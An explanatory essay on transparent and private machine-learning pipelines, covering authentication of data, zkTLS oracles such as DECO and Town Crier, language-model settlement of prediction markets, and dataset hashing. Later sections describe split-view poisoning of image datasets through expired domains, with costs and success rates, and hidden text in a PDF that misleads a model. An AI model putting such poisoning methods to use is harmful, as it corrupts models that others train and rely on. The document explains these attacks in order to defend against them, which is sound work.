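# Transparent versus private data pipelines for machine learning: when authenticated but public inputs suffice

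## The parts of a machine-learning pipeline and the protections they can have

A machine-learning pipeline is the chain of steps that turns raw data into a trained model and then uses the model to answer queries. Most pipelines involve several organisations. One holds the data, another rents out the computers, another owns the model, and the people who rely on the answers may belong to none of them, so each party has to trust the others a good deal. Some tools from cryptography and hardware security let a party prove where its data came from and what it computed, while others hide the data or the model from unauthorised people. A *transparent pipeline* uses only the proofs and leaves its data and computation visible to whoever checks them. A *private pipeline* also hides the data or the model, which usually takes more resources.

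The distinction between transparent and private pipelines grew out of work on "props", short for protected pipelines. *Props for Machine-Learning Security* (Juels and Koushanfar, 2024) proposed them mainly for private data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the transparent variant by name.

### One record, from source to output

Suppose a hospital stores a patient's blood-test result, and a company wants to use it to train a diagnostic model. The hospital is the source, since its systems hold the original. The hospital can record a wrong value by mistake or on purpose. The patient is the data contributor, who downloads the record and passes it on, and who can change a figure or invent the whole document. A company that receives a PDF from a patient can't tell whether the patient has done either, as Juels and Koushanfar point out with a very similar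 example.

The company pools the record with many others, throws out bad entries, attaches labels and sets some records aside for testing. Datasets often pass through a hub, a site such as Hugging Face that stores and distributes datasets and models. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) warn in *Atlas* that a malicious hub can present a dataset with a signature that belongs to something else.

Then comes training, which is a search for numbers. The model is a function f_θ that maps an input x to a prediction, and θ stands for its parameters, also called weights. The trainer measures the loss ℓ(y, f_θ(x)), that is, how far the prediction lies from the right answer y, and shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers it:

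θ ← θ − η ∇ℓ(y, f_θ(x))

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and η is the step size. The trainer repeats this update over the whole dataset, usually many times. A dishonest trainer can skip steps to save money or add poisoned records, which are examples designed to teach the model a hidden fault. The trainer may rent its machines from a host, typically a cloud provider. Whoever administers those machines controls the operating system and can read or alter their memory unless the hardware prevents it.

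The finished weights belong to a model owner, who either publishes them or keeps them on a server and sells answers. The owner can misstate what data the model was trained on, or advertise one model and serve a cheaper one. Customers who only send queries and receive answers may not easily notice the substitution, as Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) note in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*.

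At the end of the pipeline, a user such as a doctor sends in a new patient's results and gets a prediction back. The owner and the host learn something about that patient from the query. Users can also craft inputs that force a wrong answer, or collect enough answers to copy the model. Outsiders have no role in the pipeline, but they can intercept the traffic, break into a hub or probe a published model for traces of its training records. Some outsiders have a legitimate interest, such as a regulator, or an insurer who acts on a prediction that somebody else requested.

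In each exchange, the *prover* makes a claim and the *verifier* checks it. A party's role can change from one exchange to the next. The patient is the prover when the company asks where the blood test came from, but the company becomes the prover when the doctor asks how it trained the model.

How much protection a pipeline needs depends on which of these parties are distrusted. In *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing*, Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi (2022) see no trust problem when a single party supplies everything for itself. Spoczynski and colleagues distrust hosts, hubs and the producers of data and models but trust the users, so their design does not cover model theft through queries.

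### Authenticity, computational integrity and confidentiality

Data have *authenticity* if they came from the source that the prover names and nobody has altered them since. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists several definitions of the term. Most are broader and require that a thing be genuine and that others can verify and trust it. The narrowest, "the property that data originated from its purported source", mentions only the origin, but it also rules out alteration, because a blood test result with one digit changed is not the result that came from the hospital. Authentic data can still be false, for example if the hospital mixed up two samples.

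*Computational integrity* means that the output y is what the stated program produces on the stated input x, or y = M(x) for a model M. The stated program must include everything that can change the output, so Juels and Koushanfar count preprocessing, postprocessing and random seeds as well as the model. For a training run, the claim is θ = Train(D, h, r), where D is the dataset, h the settings (such as the step size) and r the random choices made during training.

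*Scalable Zero Knowledge with no Trusted Setup*, by Ben-Sasson, Bentov and colleagues, states the claim formally. The claim is that a program C, given an input x and possibly a private input w that only the prover holds, reaches an output y within T steps. When there is no w, as in a transparent pipeline, the claim is only that C turns x into y within T steps, and a verifier with enough time can check it by running C.

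*Confidentiality* means that unauthorized parties learn nothing about the data, the model or the intermediate values beyond what the output reveals. NIST's entry *confidentiality* gives several similar definitions, but without the exception for what the output reveals. That exception matters in machine learning because a training run outputs an entire model, and attackers have extracted training records from models. Confidentiality is also always relative to a particular party, so the blood test can be secret from the host but open to the trainer.

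None of the three properties guarantees another. A stock exchange that signs its closing prices and posts them on its website provides authentic data that is not confidential. If a patient invents a blood test result and sends it over an encrypted connection, eavesdroppers cannot read the record, but it is still forged. A bank could run its published loan model on a doctored bank statement and attach a valid proof that the model produced the decision. The computation would be correct, but the applicant would get a loan based on money he does not have. If the applicant instead sent a genuine statement and the bank secretly swapped the model, the data would be authentic but the computation would be wrong.

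### The basic tools

A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash or digest. The common function SHA-256 produces 256-bit digests. The same file always gives the same digest. Some different files must share a digest, since there are more possible files than digests, but nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair for SHA-256. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and American, British, Australian and New Zealand partners, recommends hashes for detecting changes to datasets in storage or transit. The verifier needs to get the original digest from somewhere safe, because an attacker who can replace a file can also replace a digest stored next to it.

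A *digital signature* deals with that problem by tying the data to a key holder. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. The usual security standard requires that an attacker who has already obtained signatures on many messages of his choice still cannot sign a new one. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), enforcement on the download path remains manual, and a signature gives no protection unless someone checks it. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) cites research on Hugging Face that found that records of where models and datasets came from were widely incomplete and rarely signed.

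A *commitment* is a short value that fixes a larger piece of data, so that the party who published it cannot later change the data unnoticed. Cryptographers call this property binding. They usually also want a commitment to be hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about the data, but a transparent pipeline needs only binding. A plain hash binds well but hides poorly when the data are easy to guess, because anyone can hash every plausible blood-test value, for example, and see which one matches. Mixing a long random number into the hash prevents this.

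One can commit to a whole dataset by hashing each record, then hashing the digests in pairs, and repeating the pairing until a single digest remains, the *Merkle root*. To show that a record belongs to the dataset, the prover supplies only the neighbouring digest at each level, and the verifier uses these to recompute the path from the record to the root. This takes about log₂ n digests for a dataset of n records. With a million records, it takes 20 digests, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

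A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and therefore the machine's operator. Most mobile phones have one to protect data such as the face template that unlocks the phone. Remote users cannot see whether the isolation is in force, so TEEs also provide *attestation*, a signed statement of which program is running. In the procedure Mo and colleagues describe, the processor measures the software as it loads, signs the measurement with a key stored in the hardware, and sends the report to a service that checks the signature and compares the measurement with a known good one. TEEs require trust in the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly broken them.

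A *succinct proof*, or SNARK, lets a verifier check the output of a computation with far less work than running it again, and it needs no special hardware. The prover runs the computation and derives the proof, a short string, from it. In the system of Ben-Sasson and colleagues, for programs that use little memory, the prover's work grows roughly as T log T for a computation of T steps, while the part of the verifier's work that depends on T grows only as log T. A succinct proof may also be *zero-knowledge*, meaning that it reveals nothing beyond the truth of what it proves. Balan and colleagues point out that proofs without this property are still useful when a computation is public and somebody wants to avoid repeating it.

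### Three meanings of "public"

Public data, in the ordinary sense, are visible to everyone, and nobody can make them private again. Examples include an exchange's closing prices and transactions on a public blockchain.

People also use "public" more loosely for data that the prover shows only to the verifier, as when an applicant shows a bank statement to a lender but does not publish it.

Cryptographers use "public input" in yet another sense, to mean the part of a proof's claim that the prover and verifier both hold. ZKProof, a community that works towards standards for zero-knowledge proofs, calls this the instance. Its reference document allows the instance to be known only to those two parties or to outsiders as well. The prover's private input is the witness, the w of the formal definition above.

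A public input can leave the underlying data completely hidden. *Proof systems*, from the technical documentation of the private-payment cryptocurrency Zcash, gives about the simplest case: the prover shows that it knows some data with a given digest, and only the digest is public. In an example from ZKProof, a hedge fund proves that it is solvent, and the public input is a set of encrypted and certified bank records. Publishing those records would not reveal the portfolio. So when a specification lists "the dataset" as a public input, it matters a great deal to the people in the dataset whether that means the records themselves or only their Merkle root.

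When the inputs to a transparent pipeline are public, whoever does the checking can read them, whether that is one auditor or everybody. The word "transparent" is also confusing, because Balan and colleagues follow cryptographers in using it for proof systems that need no trusted setup, a preparatory step that somebody has to carry out honestly. A proof system can be transparent in that sense and still keep the prover's data secret.

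### Why privacy needs integrity

Someone who wants confidentiality also has to care about the other protections, as an example from Allen and colleagues shows. A person sends a medical question to a language model over a private channel, but the program at the other end forwards every prompt to an insurance company. The encryption keeps out everyone except the recipient, so it cannot stop the recipient from leaking the question.

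Users can protect their questions by checking the program before sending it anything. With a TEE, the program can create its own encryption key inside the isolated memory, and the attestation can cover both that key and the program's measurement. The user's software compares the measurement with that of a program whose code someone has examined, and encrypts the question to the key only if the two match. If nobody has examined the code, the attestation identifies the program but doesn't show whether it will keep the question private.

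When a program on someone else's machine handles readable data, confidentiality depends on computational integrity. But a user who runs the model on his own computer needs no proof from a host, and some cryptographic methods compute on data without any single party seeing them in readable form. Computational integrity does not require the data to be confidential. The exchange has to keep its signing key secret, but the prices can be public, and so can any computation on them that a verifier wants to repeat.

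## The argument that authenticated public inputs are enough

An exchange's closing prices are already public, so a pipeline that computes on them gains nothing by hiding them. The same is true of other pipelines with open data only under certain conditions. Props are a useful first example because their designers built them for secret data and later dropped the secrecy.

### Props with and without secrecy

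A prop carries data from a website to a machine-learning model in three stages. First, an *oracle* fetches the data from a named source and proves to others that it came from there. A protected computer, typically a TEE, then trains a model on the data or runs an existing one. Finally, the computer releases the result with an attestation that lists the data sources and identifies the program by its hash. In the version Allen and colleagues describe, users also check the program's attestation before they send anything.

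Juels and Koushanfar designed props for pages behind a login, such as bank accounts and patient portals. The website's owner doesn't have to change anything or even know about the prop, because the user opens the connection.

When a prop runs an existing model, it also needs a *pinned model*, which consists of a specification S = (E, M) and a way to prove that the output Y came from applying S to the input X. Here M is the model and E is the rest of its execution environment. The specification can be exact, or as loose as the web address of a commercial chatbot. With a loose specification, the customer knows which service answered, but the provider can change the model without telling anyone. Juels and Koushanfar call this weaker guarantee model consistency. Outsiders who want to replicate a result or test the model for weaknesses need the exact specification.

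Juels and Koushanfar remark that props also work on public data, where privacy "isn't at issue" but a proof that Y = M(X) still gives people a reason to trust Y. In 2026 Allen and colleagues developed this into a *transparent* variant, in which data and computation need only be authenticated and the data may come from the public or the private web. Private-web data can be used this way because a user can log in to their bank, fetch a statement and show it openly to whoever needs it. The user still needs an oracle to authenticate the statement, because nobody else can log in to check it against the bank's copy.

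### Five premises

The case for the transparent variant rests on five premises:

1. No party needs the inputs or the intermediate values kept secret.
2. Whoever relies on the output can check where the inputs came from.
3. The source is reliable for the purpose at hand, and an attacker cannot cheaply write into it.
4. The verifier can check the computation at an acceptable cost.
5. Seeing the inputs, and the model if its owner publishes it, gives an adversary no important advantage, now or later.

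If all five hold, secrecy adds cost without countering a relevant threat.

A private pipeline also needs premises 2, 3 and 4, since encrypting a forged record doesn't make it genuine. If one of these fails, the builder usually needs a better source or a more efficient check, and secrecy won't help. Secrecy helps when premise 1 or 5 fails. Premise 1 is about people with a claim to secrecy, such as patients, whether or not anyone would misuse their data. Premise 5 is about the harm an adversary could do with information that nobody had asked to keep secret. It includes "later" because nobody can undo publication, and a harmless dataset may become revealing once someone links it to another.

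### A market that settles on a headline

On prediction markets such as Polymarket, people trade contracts on future events. A "Yes" contract pays a fixed sum, say one dollar, if the event happens, and nothing otherwise. To decide what happened, Polymarket uses a system called UMA. Anyone can propose an outcome by putting down a deposit, and holders of UMA's token vote if someone challenges the proposal.

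Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, proposes using a language model to resolve prediction markets. His proposal appears in *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, published by a16z crypto, an investor in the industry. A market's creator would commit on a blockchain to an exact model, a prompt and a set of sources, all of which traders could inspect before betting. The model would later read the sources, and its answer would settle the bets.

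Suppose a market on whether an airport strike will end by Friday is settled by a model that reads a headline in a named newspaper. The headline, the prompt and the model don't need to be secret. The operator may object that a copycat market could settle its own bets with the same answer without paying for it, which Allen and colleagues call freeloading. One remedy they mention is a proof that convinces only the customer who ordered it, and the headline can stay public under that remedy.

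Traders can look up the headline, but editors rewrite headlines. The market therefore needs an authenticated copy of the headline as it read at settlement, which an oracle can provide.

The reliability of the source is a much bigger worry. In November 2025 Polymarket had a bet on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian city of Myrnohrad, and it relied on an online map by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research organisation. According to 404 Media's *Unauthorized Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*, the map showed a fake Russian advance, the bet resolved, and the advance vanished. ISW (2025) confirmed that someone had made an unauthorised edit to its map that month, though it did not mention betting in its statement. An oracle would have delivered the false map with a valid proof of origin.

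Attackers can also pressure the people who write the source. Fabian (2026), in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*, describes how bettors reacted to his report for The Times of Israel that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Beit Shemesh. Bettors had staked more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and intercepted missiles did not count. Some of them demanded that he rewrite the report to say the missile had been intercepted. They threatened his life and offered him money, but he refused.

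When a contract's payout depends on a market price, a trader can manipulate the payout without tampering with the price source. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) describes traders who hold such a contract and trade the underlying asset near settlement to push its price. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, cites evidence consistent with this in short-lived Bitcoin markets and notes that the attack does not compromise the oracle.

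How reliable a source has to be depends on the money at stake. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker who buys the losing contracts for almost nothing once the true outcome is clear, forces a false settlement and redeems them at full value. If he buys n contracts at a price p and redeems them for a dollar each, he gains n(1 − p), which is $98,000 for 100,000 contracts at two cents. Premise 3 holds only if corrupting the source would cost him more than that, counting the risk of failure and punishment. A local newspaper might be reliable enough for a $500 market but not for a $5 million one. a16z crypto recommends diverse sources, which force an attacker to corrupt several at once.

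The operator could help a little by hiding the name of the newspaper, since attackers would not know which one to target. But the traders would then be betting under a rule they could not read.

Reading one headline takes very little computation, and any trader with a copy of the model can repeat it. Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* objects that the second run may give a different answer. Graphics processors carry out thousands of calculations at once, and the order in which they finish varies, which causes small differences in the results that can add up. A trader who lost could rerun the prompt and get the opposite result. The company EigenAI reports identical outputs in 10,000 test runs after it held the hardware and mathematical libraries constant. Attestation and succinct proofs avoid the problem because neither relies on rerunning the model. But if the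 model runs only on its owner's servers, traders may again face the problem of model consistency.

Still, a committed program is easier to check than a vote. In March 2025 a Polymarket market with about $7 million in trading volume settled as if Ukraine had agreed to a mineral deal with the United States, although public evidence showed that it had not. UMA defines the winning vote as the correct outcome, as Liu and colleagues explain, so the losing traders could not use that evidence to appeal.

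A program that everyone can check can still give wrong answers. Allen and colleagues report a test by Chainlink Labs in which GPT-4o settled 1,660 Polymarket questions and got 89.3% right overall and 99.7% right on sports. The answers that people submit to UMA are right 98.2% of the time. Far stronger models have replaced GPT-4o since its release in 2024, but none will be right every time, and a wrong answer can have a valid proof of computational integrity just as a right one can.

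An adversary gains no advantage from a headline that everyone has read, but he can use the published model and prompt to test wordings privately until he finds one that the model gets wrong. To profit, he must also get that wording into the newspaper, so premise 5 depends here on premise 3. The headline market therefore does not need secrecy, provided that corrupting the newspaper costs more than the bets could pay.

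### A loan decided from bank statements

In Juels and Koushanfar's loan example, an applicant fetches his statements from his bank, runs the lender's model on his own phone and sends the lender only the decision and a proof. If the lender switched to the transparent variant, anyone who wanted to check the decision could see the statements and the computation.

The middle premises are fairly sound. An oracle can show that the statements came from the bank, and Bob cannot easily change the bank's records. This blocks a forgery that Allen and colleagues illustrate, in which hidden text in a PDF makes the model read inflated figures while a loan officer sees nothing wrong. Bob can still make his genuine record look better, for example by borrowing from a friend the day before the statement closes, so a well-designed model would use several months of statements. A scoring model for a few pages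 of figures also takes little compute to rerun.

But premise 1 fails. Bank statements show what Bob earns, where he shops and which doctors he pays, and he has good reason to keep that from strangers. Premise 5 fails too, since a fraudster could use the details to impersonate him. Publishing the model creates a further risk. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) reports that lenders often keep their scoring algorithms secret on the grounds that consumers would game them and competitors would copy them. Authenticating the inputs makes gaming harder because applicants cannot invent figures, but they can still rearrange their finances to suit the model.

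For many loans, it would be enough to show the statements to the lender alone. Borrowers already upload their statements to lenders, and ordinary encryption keeps outsiders from reading them in transit. If Bob accepts that the lender reads everything, and nobody else needs to check the decision, premise 1 holds again, and the pipeline is still transparent to its only verifier, the lender.

The repair has limits. Trask and colleagues describe a *copy problem*, which is that once someone has shared information, no technical barrier stops the recipient from misusing it. Bob has to trust the lender for as long as it keeps his file, and the lender has to protect the file from theft. Bob also faces a *bundling problem*, because he cannot easily show the few figures that matter without the rest of the statement. If an investor later buys the loan and wants to verify the decision, the lender must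 either share the statements or ask the investor to trust it. A proof that hides the statements is worth using in that case.

### Which property counters which threat

The two cases involve quite different threats, and confidentiality counters only some of them.

| Threat | What counters it |
|---|---|
| An applicant edits a bank statement | Authenticity |
| An applicant hides misleading text in a document | Authenticity, unless the source lets him write the text |
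| The operator runs a cheaper model or another prompt | Computational integrity |
| The host or an outsider reads the applicant's transactions | Confidentiality of the data |
| A competitor copies the model's weights | Confidentiality of the model |
| An attacker rehearses on the model | Confidentiality of the model, in part, since he may still send it queries |
| Someone alters the map or bribes the reporter | None of the three; independent sources help |
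| A trained model gives away its training records | None of the three; the output itself must reveal less |
| The operator withholds an unwelcome result | None of the three; the system must guarantee availability |

### The view that verification needs privacy

Some people in the industry think verification is worth little by itself. Chainscore Labs, which sells blockchain services, argues this bluntly in *Why 'Verifiable AI' Is a Meaningless Term Without Privacy*. It says the word "verifiable" adds nothing because everything on a public blockchain is verifiable anyway. It also says public verification exposes the model's weights, which destroys their commercial value, and turns every query into a permanent public record that may break privacy law.

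This is mainly an objection to premise 1, because it assumes that some party always has a model or data to protect. It is also an objection to premise 5, since competitors could copy a published model or act on its answers first. Both objections are sound for a medical service or a proprietary model. They apply little to a market that settles by running an openly available model on a newspaper headline. Chainscore Labs itself lists open models, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion, as a use for public verification.

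The claim that public computations need no further proof is even weaker. Running a model on a blockchain can cost several orders of magnitude more than running it in the cloud, according to Allen and colleagues, so in practice the model runs elsewhere and someone has to show that the result is correct. Blockchain systems called zk-rollups already use succinct proofs to show that public transactions were processed correctly, without using the zero-knowledge property.

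A better argument against openness comes from research by Fábrega and colleagues, summarised in the same survey, on trading algorithms that groups of investors share. The inputs can be entirely public, and the investors may be happy to publish the strategy too, so premise 1 can hold. But an outsider who can predict a purchase can buy just before it and sell just afterwards, at the higher price that the purchase caused. The investors lose money, so premise 5 fails even though the pipeline contains no personal data. Hiding the strategy stops outsiders from doing this, but insiders who know the trades in advance can then exploit the investors in much the same way. Fábrega and colleagues proved that such algorithms cannot avoid this trade-off. So even when openness does harm, secrecy may only shift the advantage from outsiders to insiders.

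### Structured transparency

Trask and colleagues started instead with sensitive data that people would like to use, and asked how to permit the good uses without the bad ones. They use the term *structured transparency* for a system that enforces rules about who may know what, when, and what they may do with it. In a secret ballot, for example, the public learns the count but nobody learns how a neighbour voted. Despite the name, such a system may hide almost everything, so it can be the opposite of a transparent pipeline.

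The framework has five components, and separates privacy from verification:

- Input privacy lets someone process information without seeing it.
- Output privacy prevents recipients from working back from the result to the inputs.
- Input verification shows that the information came from a source the recipient trusts.
- Output verification shows that the processing was correct.
- Flow governance determines who can change the rules.

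Input verification corresponds roughly to authenticity, output verification to computational integrity, and input privacy to confidentiality. Output privacy concerns what the result itself reveals, which confidentiality does not cover. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* applies this scheme to AI governance.

Trask and colleagues stress that not every situation needs all five. The headline market needs both kinds of verification and neither kind of privacy. They describe the reverse case, an energy company that learns from household smart meters. The households need privacy because detailed readings can reveal when people are at home and even which television channel they watch. Trask and colleagues consider verification "likely unnecessary" because nobody gains by falsifying the data. That seems right for statistics on energy use,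 but if the readings determined the bill, a household would gain by understating them and the company would want them authenticated.

None of the five premises covers flow governance, although a transparent pipeline needs it too. The newspaper may close before the airport strike ends, or the model may give an obviously absurd answer. a16z crypto accepts that people would still have to decide which models to trust and what to do about obvious errors. If they can make those decisions after betting starts, traders have to trust those people as well as the newspaper and the model.

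## How data is shown to come from its source

Premise 2 holds if whoever relies on a pipeline's output can check where the inputs came from. This is easiest when the source signs its data, because people can still check the signature years later, even on a copy from a stranger.

Few websites sign the data they show. The JSON Web Token format bundles data with a signature, but websites use it mainly for login details. Juels and Koushanfar note that most data behind logins do not come in this form. An extension called TLS-N would add signatures to ordinary web connections, but every website would have to upgrade first. Zhang, Maram and colleagues (2019) also object in *DECO* that a website that signs data could decide which data its users may take elsewhere. For example, a bank might refuse to sign anything that helps its customers borrow from a competitor.

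### Why an ordinary web connection is not enough

Most websites protect their pages with TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind the "https" in a web address. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the bank's server sends a certificate that ties its public key to the bank's name and signs a fresh value to show that it holds the matching private key. The server and Bob's browser then agree on keys that only they hold.

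After the handshake, the bank's server stops signing. It encrypts each message with a shared key and adds a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag computed from the message and a second shared key. Bob's browser recomputes the tag. If the two tags match, the message came from the bank, because only Bob and the bank have the key and Bob knows he did not write the message.

The lender can't reason this way, because Bob had the key too. He could change a balance of $200 to $20,000, compute a new tag, encrypt the result and hand over a recording that looks exactly like a real one. The bank's signature from the handshake proves only that somebody connected to the bank.

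### Pages that anyone can open

A trader who doubts the headline used to settle a prediction market can check the newspaper's website himself at settlement. He needs other evidence of what the site showed only if he checks later. A program on a blockchain always needs such evidence, because it cannot open web pages.

The usual solution is a committee of oracle servers that fetch the same page independently and combine their results by a fixed rule, such as taking the median price or the most common wording. Allen and colleagues explain that the result is authentic as long as the dishonest servers stay below some share of the committee, such as a third. A committee of 31 could then tolerate ten dishonest members. Each server makes one ordinary page request, so the method doesn't need special hardware, unusual cryptography or cooperation from the newspaper.

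The committee's servers must be independent, since 31 servers under one owner are no better than one. The page must also look the same to every visitor. Zhang and colleagues point out that online shops sometimes vary their prices with the customer's postcode, so honest committee members could disagree about a publicly listed price. Newspapers edit their headlines, so the members must also agree on when to read the page.

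A committee can't fetch Bob's bank statement this way, because every server would need his password and Bob would have to trust all 31 with his account. Public data are therefore easier to authenticate than private data, even when the owner is willing to show the private data. The methods for pages behind a login use a single connection to the website, and they all need extra protection against forgery by Bob.

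### Pages behind a login

Town Crier, the first oracle of this kind, runs a program inside a TEE to fetch the page. Bob sends the program his encrypted password, the page's address and his question. The program logs in over TLS and releases the answer with an attestation. The TLS keys stay in the TEE's isolated memory, so neither Bob nor the machine's operator can use them to forge a page. Town Crier's documentation also describes a program on a blockchain that collects requests from other programs there and passes the answers back.

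Users do not have to trust the operator, but they do have to trust that Intel implemented SGX, the TEE used here, properly. That has not always been safe to assume, as Allen and colleagues describe a flaw, ÆPIC Leak, that let an attacker extract secrets and forge attestations using software alone. Zhang and colleagues observe that using several TEEs can give better protection against false data but not against leaks, because a single broken TEE is enough to expose the user's password. A pipeline that reads only public pages handles no password, so it can use several TEEs to protect against false data without that risk.

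DECO, the system of Zhang and colleagues, does without special hardware. Bob and the verifier, here the lender, jointly play the part of one browser. With an older type of TLS encryption, which is the easiest to follow, it works like this:

1. The bank's server sends a signed value Y_S = s_S·G. G is a fixed public point on an elliptic curve, and s_S is the server's secret number. Multiplying G by a number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result. Bob and the lender both check the certificate and the signature.
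2. The lender picks a secret number s_L and gives Bob s_L·G. Bob picks his own number s_B and sends the server the sum s_B·G + s_L·G. To the server this looks like a normal reply from one browser.
3. The server multiplies the sum by s_S and gets the shared secret Z. Bob can compute s_B·Y_S and the lender can compute s_L·Y_S. The two parts add up to Z, but neither party knows the other's part.
4. Bob and the lender feed their parts into a *two-party computation*, a method for computing a result from two secrets without either party seeing the other's. Bob gets the encryption key and half of the MAC key, and the lender gets the other half. Together they compute the tag for Bob's request, and Bob fetches his statement.
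5. Bob gives the lender the bank's reply, still encrypted. Only then does the lender reveal its half of the MAC key. Bob can now check the tag, but he can no longer change what he handed over.

Bob can then show the statement by handing over the key that decrypts it. TLS uses a separate key for each direction, so he can keep secret the key that protects the password he sent. If he wants to hide part of the statement, he has to give a zero-knowledge proof about the rest.

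Zhang and colleagues timed their most complex application, a bet on a share price, at 13.77 seconds between two nearby machines. The zero-knowledge proof took 12.97 of those seconds, and the joint connection took half a second. A user who doesn't need to keep the data private could skip the proof and finish about as fast as with Town Crier, which takes about 0.6 seconds for a similar task.

DECO is slower over long distances because the two parties exchange many messages. With one machine in Ohio and the other in Oregon, the joint connection took 5.37 seconds under TLS 1.2, not counting work the machines could do in advance. The newer TLS 1.3 uses a single key for encryption and tags, so Bob and the verifier have to split the whole key, and the joint work grows with the length of the request. For a two-kilobyte request, that work took about nine seconds over the same distance.

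Showing the whole page also prevents what Zhang and colleagues call a context-integrity attack. Suppose Bob sends his bank's customer service a message containing the text "balance: $5000". He then opens his sent messages over the authenticated connection and reveals only that text to a lender. The text did come from the bank's server, but it isn't evidence of his balance. A lender who saw the whole page would notice this immediately. If Bob hides the rest of the page, he must also prove that the text appeared in the right place, and much of the DECO paper is about how to do that efficiently.

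When a page is private, DECO gives full assurance only to the verifier who takes part in the handshake. A lender in that role does not have to trust anyone else. An investor who buys the loan later has less assurance, because Bob and the lender together had all the keys and could have invented the session. An independent oracle can take the lender's place and sign a statement of what it saw, but then everyone has to trust that the oracle didn't help Bob. Blockchain programs can't take part in a handshake, so they always depend on such oracles. Zhang and colleagues suggest that they ask several and accept the majority answer.

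A third method makes the oracle a *proxy*, which relays all traffic between Bob and the bank. The oracle records the encrypted traffic but cannot read it, and Bob later reveals or proves what it contained. Because Bob holds the complete key during the session, he and the oracle do not need to perform a joint computation on every message.

Zhang and colleagues keep the joint handshake in this version. In a common type of TLS encryption, a dishonest user can find a second key that decrypts the same recording to a different text with a valid tag, so Bob must commit to his half of the key before he learns the whole key. The proxy oracles that Allen and colleagues describe drop even the joint handshake, which makes them simpler and faster.

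A proxy's weak point is the network between it and the bank's server. Bob knows the key, so he could forge the bank's replies if he managed to insert them there. One way to do this is BGP hijacking, in which an attacker gives internet routers false directions so that traffic for the bank goes to him instead. Such attacks are hard to carry out, and using proxies in several places makes them harder, but Allen and colleagues recommend the joint handshake when the stakes are high.

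All of these methods are in use. Chainlink offers commercial versions of Town Crier and DECO, and the Ethereum Foundation's TLSNotary uses the joint handshake. zkPass runs as a proxy by default and switches to the joint handshake for websites that do not support proxies. The industry calls all of them "zkTLS", although the versions that rely on TEEs use no zero-knowledge proofs, and a user who shows the whole page doesn't need them.

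### One hash for a billion documents

A training set can contain a billion documents, which makes it impractical to run a handshake with a witness for each one, so publishers use hashes instead. In the simplest method, the publisher signs a *manifest*, which lists the hash of every file. Anyone who downloads a file can hash it and compare the result with the list.

For a dataset of 2³⁰ documents (about 1.07 billion), a manifest of 32-byte hashes takes up 34 gigabytes. That is manageable for a company that downloads the whole dataset, but a burden for someone who wants to check one document. With a Merkle tree, that person needs only the 32-byte root and a 960-byte proof, made up of one hash for each of the tree's 30 levels.

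The root alone is of little use to a trainer whose copy is incomplete, because one missing file changes the root without showing what is wrong. The trainer also needs the individual hashes to throw out the bad files and keep the others.

Trainers may also want to check data while the training runs. Models learn from small groups of examples called minibatches, and trainers often try several minibatch sizes before settling on one. Stokes, England and Kane point out in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* that a publisher who hashes whole minibatches has to do so again for every possible size. Hashing each record separately avoids this but makes the list of hashes longer.

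### Pictures that change after publication

Many image datasets list the web addresses of images instead of including the images. LAION-5B, for example, has five billion addresses with captions, and users download the pictures from the original websites. Maintainers publish lists because of storage costs, privacy and copyright.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker can exploit datasets distributed as lists of picture addresses. A website's owner leases its name. If the owner stops paying, anyone can buy the name and choose which picture appears at the listed address. Carlini and colleagues call this *split-view poisoning* because the maintainer saw the original picture and later users get the replacement.

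At 2023 prices, the attack cost $60 a year for control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M and at least 0.1% of another dataset, COYO-700M. Older datasets were generally more exposed, but new ones were also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and some of the domain names in it had already expired on the day of its release.

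Such small shares are enough to do damage. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, one in every 400,000, and trained a model on it. An attacker can't change the captions, so the researchers replaced pictures whose captions already suited the attack. The model then mislabelled a chosen image in 60% of their attempts. In a second experiment, attacks on a filter for obscene pictures succeeded more than 90% of the time.

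They also bought six expired domain names from each dataset to find out whether people still downloaded the pictures. Their server answered every request with "not found", and in six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They found no sign that anyone had actually carried out the attack.

If a dataset's maintainer records a hash of each picture before an attacker takes over the website hosting it, the attacker cannot get replacement pictures into a downloader's copy of the dataset. The downloader hashes each picture and discards it if the result differs from the maintainer's. Hashes do not help if the content was already malicious when it was first collected, as with a Wikipedia edit timed to land just before a snapshot.

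A hash check also rejects harmless changes, because shrinking a picture or saving it in another format changes its hash. Carlini and colleagues compared the original files of Conceptual Captions, a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million pictures, with a fresh download from 2023. They found 2.9 million pictures still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, though there is no reason to think that more than a handful were malicious.

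*Perceptual hashes*, which COYO-700M includes, are meant to stay the same when a picture changes only slightly. But an attacker can craft a poisoned picture with the same perceptual hash as the original, so these hashes are little use against this attack. The maintainer could solve the problem by distributing the pictures, but often has no right to do so, even when anyone can view them. As such pictures disappear, a transparent pipeline that depends on them may become impossible to check.

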